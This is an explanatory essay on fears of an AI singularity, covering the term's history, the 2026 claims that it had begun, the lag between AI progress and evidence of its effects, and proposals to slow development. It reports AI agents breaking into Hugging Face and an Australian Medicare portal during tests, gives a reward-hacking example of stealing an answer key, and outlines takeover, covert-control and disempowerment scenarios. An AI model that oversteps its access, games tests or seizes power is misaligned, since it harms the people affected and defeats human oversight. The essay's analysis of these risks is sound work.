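# Fears of an AI singularity: the scenarios and which of them are taken seriously

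## What do people mean by an AI singularity?

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world faster than people can predict, understand or control. There is no agreed definition stricter than that. Some writers mean the arrival of a machine cleverer than any person. Others mean a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. A looser usage, common in the technology industry since early 2026, covers any period when AI speeds up science and business so much that people struggle to keep pace. The fears vary with the usage. Someone who fears the singularity may be thinking of machines seizing power, people ending up inside computers, an AI steering everyone without their noticing, or people gradually ceasing to matter to the institutions that run their lives.

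*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary widely. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), requires only that AGI match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, a much weaker standard. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little human direction. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. For example, a system that engineers ask to do well on a test might steal the answer key instead of solving the problems.

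### From an obituary to a date

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no sensible value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. The word entered the history of technology through *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer. Ulam recalls a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The change appeared to be heading for an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, without mentioning thinking machines or saying which of them chose the word, though later writers credit von Neumann.

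The idea is older. Fisher and Severini find it in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later predicted that technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction failed, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from growth curves.

The idea that machines could bring about a singularity goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called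 this an "intelligence explosion", a term still used for a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. The process of an AI building its own more capable successor is now called *recursive self-improvement*. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was in favor of building one, and opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

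Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, applied the word to machines, first speaking of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece on the idea in the magazine *Omni*, part of which is reprinted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the change to the centre of a black hole, which physicists also call a singularity. The Long Now Foundation's account of the metaphor cites Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict would both fail there. Vinge also complained that, as a writer, he could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held progress back.

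Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned the complaint into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He explained why the change would be so abrupt by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, which takes generations. People can test them in their heads thousands of times faster, and a machine that was much faster still would differ from people roughly as people differ from other animals.

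Vinge considered the superhuman mind the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches". He read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, though a great deal of it. He thought Good had recognized the runaway growth of machine intelligence but missed its worst consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Unlike most people who make such predictions, Vinge also described what would happen if his failed. If brains turned out to be vastly more powerful than the computers of 1992, or if machine minds proved impossible, hardware would level off early in the 21st century, no superhuman mind would emerge, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

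The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity itself, which he pictures as a merging of human and machine intelligence, by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain it, any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off. Before or as it levels off, a successor takes over and improves faster, so the successive curves together produce steady exponential growth. The argument is weakest in assuming that a successor will appear every time, because the main reason to expect one is that successors have appeared before.

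### Three meanings that can come apart

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to separate them in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's *accelerating change* school holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the future will bring more change than the recent past would lead people to expect. Its strong version adds that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong version adds that no lesser mind can predict anything about that future. The *intelligence explosion* school, which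 includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that cleverer minds can build minds cleverer still. In its strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so growth behaves like a nuclear chain reaction and reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims contradict one another, although the core claims support one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. She would be assuming that a lesser mind can predict that world, which Vinge denies, and that research will continue at a human pace after machines have taken it over, which Good denies.

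Each meaning can hold without the others. Chips are a case of acceleration alone. For decades transistor counts doubled every couple of years while human engineers led the design work, and the trend was steady enough that manufacturers used it to plan years ahead. Acceleration made that future easier to predict. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a small case of the horizon alone. Yudkowsky noted that a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to predict its moves. Yet Deep Blue never designed a better chess computer. Even a poor player could predict that he would lose to it, which seems a good reason to doubt the strong claim that *nothing* beyond the horizon is foreseeable. The only example of an explosion alone is a thought experiment. Suppose that after ten years without progress, one laboratory found a program that could redesign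 itself over a weekend. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from past progress. If the laboratory had managed to keep the program's goal fixed, outsiders might foresee roughly where it would end up, even if they couldn't follow any of the steps.

Three is not the limit, either. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories.

Most of the fears don't require any of the strong claims. They can start from a weaker one, that technology changes society faster than people can understand the changes. By the time people have worked out what one version did to jobs, elections or friendships, they are already using a different one. This is close to Vinge's horizon without the superhuman mind, and even closer to what Ulam reported in 1958. This broad meaning doesn't specify whether people fail to predict, understand or control the technology. These abilities are separate.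 Meteorologists understand a good deal about hurricanes and can predict a hurricane's track some days ahead, but they can't turn it aside. Anyone who says that AI has outrun people should specify which of these abilities has failed. The broad meaning is also a matter of degree and gives no date, so two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree on whether the singularity has begun.

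### The announcements of 2026

That disagreement became public in 2026, when several people who build AI systems or earn their living from them announced that the singularity had started or was close.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said in early January that AI had already reached the singularity. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that AI had greatly raised his productivity (Ziua News, *Elon Musk spune că "singularitatea" AI este deja atinsă*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also spoke of the singularity in May. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) dates his remark to 20 May, after Google's developer conference, while *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) places the same phrase on a Stanford University podcast, so Hassabis may well have used it twice.

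Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke about the singularity on a podcast in July, days after his company disclosed that its models had broken into another firm's systems; ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him. In August, Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, used the term in a letter to investors, which TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026) quotes. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the subject in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok and published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Musk returned to the subject in November, just after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical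 problem dating from the nineteenth century. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) covered that exchange.

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Words | Meaning intended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | early January | "we have entered the singularity" | Accelerating change, to judge by the post he was answering | Kahn |
| Demis Hassabis | 20 May | "in the foothills of the singularity" | An event still ahead, for which present agents are a dress rehearsal | Shivam |
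| Elon Musk | 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | None stated | Shivam |
| Sam Altman | 25 July | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | Probably an early form of self-improvement, to judge by his 2025 essay | ABC News |
| Patrick and John Collison | 19 August | "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" | A break in economic trends, above all in the founding of firms | TechSpot |
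| Jack Clark | 17 October | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up science until people can hardly keep up | Clark |
| Elon Musk | 22 November | "Welcome to the Singularity" | The arrival of superintelligence | El Cronista |

Three of the rows are Musk's, and he uses the term in at least two senses. Altman had been more careful in writing than he was on the podcast. In his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", he claimed only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and, as Shivam notes, said outright that this was different from a system updating its own code with no human involved. ABC News took the podcast remark to mean that AI had reached the threshold at which it can improve itself. That may be a fair reading of what he said in July, but it is a bigger claim than the one in his essay.

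The Collisons acknowledged that "singularity" is a fuzzy and perhaps overworked term. In the wording that TechSpot quotes, they "decided" that it began on 1 January, which reads more like a planning assumption than a discovery. Stripe told Kahn that from January incorporations through Atlas, its service for setting up companies, more than doubled, that sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and that the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. But Stripe's customers are not the whole economy, and the company has an interest in the claim, because it used the supposed turning point to argue to investors that it should stay private. A Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census data, which Kahn also cites, shows a narrower change. One-person firms have risen by 20% since 2025, while the founding of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. These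 figures are decent evidence of acceleration in one part of business life, but not evidence about whether any machine is cleverer than a person.

Clark, who made the fullest case, defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He pointed to AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, laboratory equipment that AI systems can increasingly run by themselves, and Anthropic's own researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He cited Vinge's 1993 essay for authority, but the sentence he quoted starts from greater-than-human intelligence, which Clark's definition does not require. A sharp and lasting speed-up in research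 would be enough to meet Clark's definition, but it would meet Vinge's only if the machines doing the research were also more intelligent than people. Clark acknowledged that he was both describing these events and helping to cause them. That probably deserves some weight, since no head of a rival laboratory was there to answer him.

### The replies

Most critics judged these claims by the older meanings of the term. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he did not believe AI had crossed the threshold and did not think Altman believed it either. According to Shivam, Russell cited Altman's forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. If the singularity requires the loop, that forecast puts it in the future. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who is not known for playing down the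 dangers of AI, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Both objections apply to claims of an intelligence explosion, but not to Clark's definition, which requires little more than rapid progress.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off for good, but everything looks just as it did before. If that is right, no one living through the singularity could date it, and Altman's critics would be no better placed to do so than Altman. Bostrom also sees only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to go on learning from their work after training ends. He said using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day in the job.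 The two remarks are compatible because they concern different meanings of "singularity". Even if no one could notice crossing a horizon, outsiders could check for a feedback loop, if the companies let them, by looking at who chose the research question, who ran the experiments, and whether the next model was better as a result.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the chief executives had said what they meant. That is true of Musk's July post, but not of Clark, who supplied a definition some weeks later. Marcus also argued that the claim fails on any reading. The Week quotes one of his reasons, which is that people can still shut these systems off if they want to, and mainly greed stops them.

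How reassuring this is depends on what control means. In July more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, and the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote in their statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as Shivam reports. Marcus and Gao can both be right, because the companies could jointly switch everything off even if no company will do it alone. Whether people are then in control of AI is partly a matter of definition, but it is also a substantive question that does not depend on how intelligent the machines are.

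Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, and by August, according to The Week, he had dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". These views are consistent, because a machine could match people at most intellectual work and still be bad at designing its own successor, or its makers could choose not to let it try.

Musk's November claim is easier to judge. He named no model and offered no evidence in the post. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is perhaps an unfair test, since superintelligence usually means outperforming humans at nearly all intellectual work. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish superhuman ability in only one branch of that work, mathematics.

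So the announcements of 2026 support acceleration fairly well, support an intelligence explosion much less, and leave the question of control open. Fears of the singularity take four main forms. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize decisive power from people against their will, either suddenly or after hidden preparation. In absorption into computers, people copy their minds into machines or merge with them, and lose their bodies, their independence or perhaps themselves. Under quiet control, an AI shapes what people see, believe and want so thoroughly that it governs them without their noticing. In *gradual disempowerment*, AI gains power without seizing it, as companies, governments and households hand over one task after another because AI is cheaper or better, until human wishes have little effect on what happens.

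## How can a technology outrun our understanding of what it does to society?

Most of these fears become more serious if people learn what an AI system does to them only after it has spread. A series of ordinary delays can cause this even without a superhuman machine.

Suppose a company releases a chatbot for office work. Within weeks teenagers are asking it how to handle quarrels with their friends, a use the company hadn't planned for, and some of them stop talking to those friends. A psychologist who wants to study this needs a grant, ethics approval, a few hundred volunteers and a school year of observation, and then a journal takes months to review her paper. By the time a health ministry has read it and drafted advice for parents, the company has replaced the chatbot with one that speaks, remembers every earlier conversation and can send messages on the user's behalf. The advice may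 still be sound, but nobody has tested it on the product teenagers are now using.

The problem gets worse the more often the product changes. According to Forbes release data cited by Shivam, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. The company's next leading model followed 186 days later, and the one after that took only 73. In 2026 the gap averaged about 60 days, so the psychologist's school year would span four or five releases. Version numbers are partly a marketing decision, and some of those releases may have changed little that matters to a teenager, but the psychologist couldn't tell which ones without running the study again.

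People can understand how a technology works without knowing how it affects society. Engineers could know exactly how a chatbot works and still have no idea what it does to teenagers' friendships, because that depends on how teenagers use it.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies, jobs and habits have formed around the technology by then, and the people who depend on them resist change.

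A closely related difficulty, which lawyers call the *pacing problem*, is that technology changes faster than the research, law and institutions that deal with it. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog on technology policy, partly blames governments, which it describes as increasingly dysfunctional and unable to adapt. But even a competent legislature can fall behind. The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had to add such rules. The Act entered into force in August 2024, about six weeks before OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

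Regulators can control technologies, although Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, implies that nobody ever can. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, checks the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Chemists already know what the fumes from a new kind of engine do, because it still burns fuel. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they acted, but they did catch up. Collingridge thought nuclear power fitted his dilemma best, yet its record is much better than people feared in the 1970s. The article puts the eventual deaths from radiation after Chernobyl at about 4,000, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010. A small number of technically competent operators run the reactors, with several layers of protection, so they can take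 precautions without knowing every way a reactor might fail.

The same article finds that control is hardest where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones and social media, and where the technology has no clear boundary, as with AI. A rule written for "AI" could easily cover a spam filter and miss a dangerous agent. Bringing a technology under control late works only if the damage builds slowly and people can reverse it, as was the case with smog. Much of the disagreement between people who fear a sudden takeover and people who expect a series of fixable problems is about whether damage from AI would also be slow and reversible.

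Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, fits both patterns. A handful of companies train the models, much as a handful of operators run reactors, but their use is as widely scattered as that of smartphones. It may therefore be feasible to control training even where nobody can control use.

Collingridge also thought the dilemma could be managed. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite it far more often than they read the rest of his work, which is largely about ways around it. His recommendations were roughly the opposite of how frontier AI has developed. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialized and expensive infrastructure.

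*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the assumptions behind the dilemma, including the one about timing. AI also gives some reason to question that assumption, since a company can alter a chatbot for all its users overnight, while replacing a country's cars takes decades. But dependence on the software becomes hard to change. If a study finds errors in the letters the software writes, a hospital that has let its medical secretaries go can't rehire them overnight.

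### Social media as the precedent

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in 2004 and then spread gradually to other American colleges. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the staggered dates to compare students who had Facebook with students who did not have it yet, and found that its arrival made students' mental health worse. This is about as close to an experiment as anyone will get. But the paper came out 18 years after Facebook did, and it covers a period before the iPhone, when Facebook was a website for college students. A parent can learn little from it about a 13-year-old watching an endless feed of short videos chosen by an algorithm.

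Researchers still disagree about how much smartphones and social media harm teenagers. Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that, in large surveys of adolescents, the use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a main cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied that most of the evidence is correlational, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Both could be partly right, since a small average effect could still include serious harm to a minority.

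Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms from December 2025, about 21 years after Facebook began, without waiting for researchers to settle how they affect society. After two decades of research, it is still hard to say whether the effects are small and society managed without understanding them, or large and a generation grew up before anyone could prove it.

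### How stale is the evidence?

If AI capability doubles every *D* months, and a study takes *L* months from data collection to publication, capability grows by a factor of roughly 2^(L/D) before the results appear.

*D* is usually measured with the *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate drops to 50%. Shivam reports that the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is a factor of 180, or seven and a half doublings in about 23 months, which makes *D* about three months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024. METR then made a correction to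 its model that lowered recent values by up to 20%, and the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. From 2019 to 2025 as a whole, it was about seven months.

A trial by Hong and colleagues randomly assigned novices to attempt laboratory tasks in biology with or without help from AI models. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so *L* is six months. With a *D* of four months, the factor is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how many novices completed the whole sequence of tasks, which was reassuring about the models of mid-2025. By the time the paper appeared, the best models could handle software tasks almost three times as long as when the trial ended.

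| Lag before results appear | Growth if capability doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 23 times | 5.9 times |

These numbers measure how out of date a piece of evidence is, not how large the social effect is. METR's tasks are about software, while Hong's novices had to handle cells and pipettes, so a model with a horizon 2.8 times as long would not necessarily make a novice 2.8 times better at lab work, or better at all. A modest change in a model, such as a more agreeable tone, could also have large effects on its users without changing the horizon.

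Evidence can also become outdated after publication. In a randomized study by METR, experienced programmers working on code they knew well took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (October 2026) used that result to argue that the obstacle to productivity is now mostly organizational. By then the tools in the study were about a year and a half old, which means a factor of 23 at a doubling time of four months. Programmers may still lose time with AI, but the study can't show whether they do.

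### Late evidence in 2026

METR has run into the problem with the time horizon. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks were too short to give reliable values above that. Longer tasks would fix this, but somebody has to time skilled people doing them. A 16-hour task takes a programmer two working days, and a 160-hour task takes about a month, so the tests take longer to build as the models get better.

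Jobs are a harder case because economists have plenty of data but disagree about what it means. Stanford's "Canaries" project looks for early signs of AI's effect on employment. In its August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

One rival explanation is remote work. Most jobs that AI can do are done at a screen, as are the jobs that people can do from home. If employers have become reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet, young people would lose ground in the same occupations even without AI. Wu's analysis detected no effect of AI, but a real effect can be too small or too recent for a given method to find. A good test would be to look at jobs that are exposed to AI but must be done on site, or the reverse. Such jobs are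 scarce, though, and while economists look for them, employers keep changing the AI tools they use.

In the third case, nobody was doing research. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the summer's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better monitoring would shorten the delay before a company learns what its agent has done, and a reporting rule would shorten the delay before it tells the government.

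The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by an expert panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this predicament the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers may impose useless or unnecessary measures if they act on thin evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when a capability arrives or too late to limit the damage. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that he worried about a technology becoming entrenched over many years, while the report also warns of a sudden jump in what the systems can do.

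Anthropic, for example, has set itself an early-warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates AI research. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the late warning probably did no harm. But the threshold was meant to give early warning, and the public learned of the possible crossing almost four months later.

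### Does slow adoption give society time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the attention to capability is misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between what a model can do in a laboratory, the products companies build on it, and the spread of those products through society. The effects come with the last stage, which is slow because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganize, and products have to satisfy regulators in fields such as medicine. Electricity is the standard comparison. Factories had electric motors for decades before their owners redesigned the buildings to take advantage of them, and until then the gains were small.

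If they are right, the lag calculation uses the wrong *D*. Whether a study of AI's social effects is out of date would then depend on how quickly use has changed since the data were collected, and use changes much more slowly than METR's horizon doubles.

A good deal of evidence suggests that AI's use and effects in business are still limited. The National cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which 88% of organizations said they used AI in at least one part of their business last year, but the use of agents was below 10% in almost every business function. It also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which found that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?* (Estrada, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which only about 37% of respondents said that AI had added to their organization's earnings, in most cases by a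 small amount. Maya Mikhailov, who heads a company that sells AI software, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models.

The best figure on the other side comes from McKinsey, which found in August 2026 that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Although that is fast for office technology, the share would take about 21 months to double at that rate. After a six-month study lag, the actual share would be only 1.2 times the measured one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong case on effects that depend on how many firms use AI, such as those on wages and productivity.

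The argument from slow adoption is weaker for harms that don't need wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, so the break-in didn't depend on any customer redesigning a workflow. A teenager who confides in a chatbot needs only a phone. Averages also hide the heaviest users. According to Ramp's AI Index, which PYMNTS cites, the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of what AI companies earn from business customers. AI companies are among the most intensive users, and for some of the fears, what they do with their own models matters more than what an average insurer does.

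Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about how technological change works, and over what period to judge it, than about the machines. The electricity comparison, for example, holds as long as people have to do the reorganizing. If AI agents could do much of that work, adoption might speed up sharply, and the figures from 2025 would be a poor guide to its pace.

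### Learning faster

Evidence stays more current when the lag *L* is shorter or *D* is longer. Only the ratio of *L* to *D* matters, so halving the lag has the same effect as halving the speed of progress. Either change would have cut the factor for Hong's trial from 2.8 to 1.7.

The main attempt to shorten the lag is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture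 of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

An earlier, separate project shows a drawback redactions can have. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its conclusions on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but redaction also suits a company with trade secrets. The public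 gets a conclusion sooner but has to take much of it on trust.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Management at both companies chooses the assessors. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's response that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

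Evaluators of this kind can find out what a model can do and whether a company's safeguards work. They will learn little about the model's effects on friendships or first jobs, because those appear only among users. To study those effects, researchers would need data on how people use the products, and customer data is one of the things METR can't see at Anthropic.

Incident reporting is the other way to learn faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. Such a rule therefore would not have shortened the two months in which OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare portal. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. No court has yet tested that allegation.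 If even half of the 80 incidents are real, the public had been judging the risk from a small sample.

### Slowing down

Lengthening *D* means slowing the technology. The researchers who signed July's statement wanted governments to have a way to do this ready in case automated AI research began to compound faster than institutions could follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and that companies should slow this progress so that safety research and outside evaluation could catch up. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination across the industry and then cooperation between countries.

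Critics quickly pointed out that AI companies would gain from a slowdown. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article, notes that Amodei paired the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports, and that a pause binding China would freeze the race while American companies were ahead. Mikhailov adds that training new models costs billions, so companies preparing to sell shares would benefit from selling the models they already have. These are good reasons to distrust Anthropic as a source, but they don't affect whether *L* is too long for the current *D*.

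The objection to slowing AI development that has most weight with governments is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this objection weaker than it sounds. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American laboratories closely, for example by training on the output of their models. Chinese laboratories would therefore have less to copy if American ones slowed down. Restricting the computing power of American companies would reduce their lead, though probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models would reduce the lead less, and might even widen it.

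Delaying a release is an odd remedy for this problem, however. It gives evaluators more time to examine a model, but capabilities keep growing inside the company, and nobody learns anything about social effects while the public can't use the model. Releasing new models less often, so that people use each one for longer, would do more for the psychologist and her school year.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI later said it started that run ten days after the announcement. If capability doubles every four months, a full two-week stop would forgo growth of about 8%.

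Since October the evidence has mostly pointed the other way. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping. If the time horizon also grew twice as fast, its doubling time *D* would fall from four months to two, and it would grow by a factor of 8 during a six-month lag instead of 2.8.

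On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common limit on perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. Pachocki favours it because ordinary tests stop being useful over time, while perplexity has tracked progress since the early GPT models. Developers would agree not to go below a set value until researchers have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He acknowledges that companies measure perplexity on different texts and that it misses the large gains that come from letting a model reason at length before it answers. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at the next level and writes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. His chart shows OpenAI's progress on the measure accelerating steeply in 2026, and he was still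 asking the other companies to agree on where the first limit should be.

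## Could AI improve itself in a runaway, and has that begun?

In 1965, I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating without anyone deciding to speed it up. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, but the best public estimate is that their contribution is still too small to keep progress accelerating by itself. That estimate is based on poor data, and a plausible change to one number would reverse its conclusion.

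### Good's argument, premise by premise

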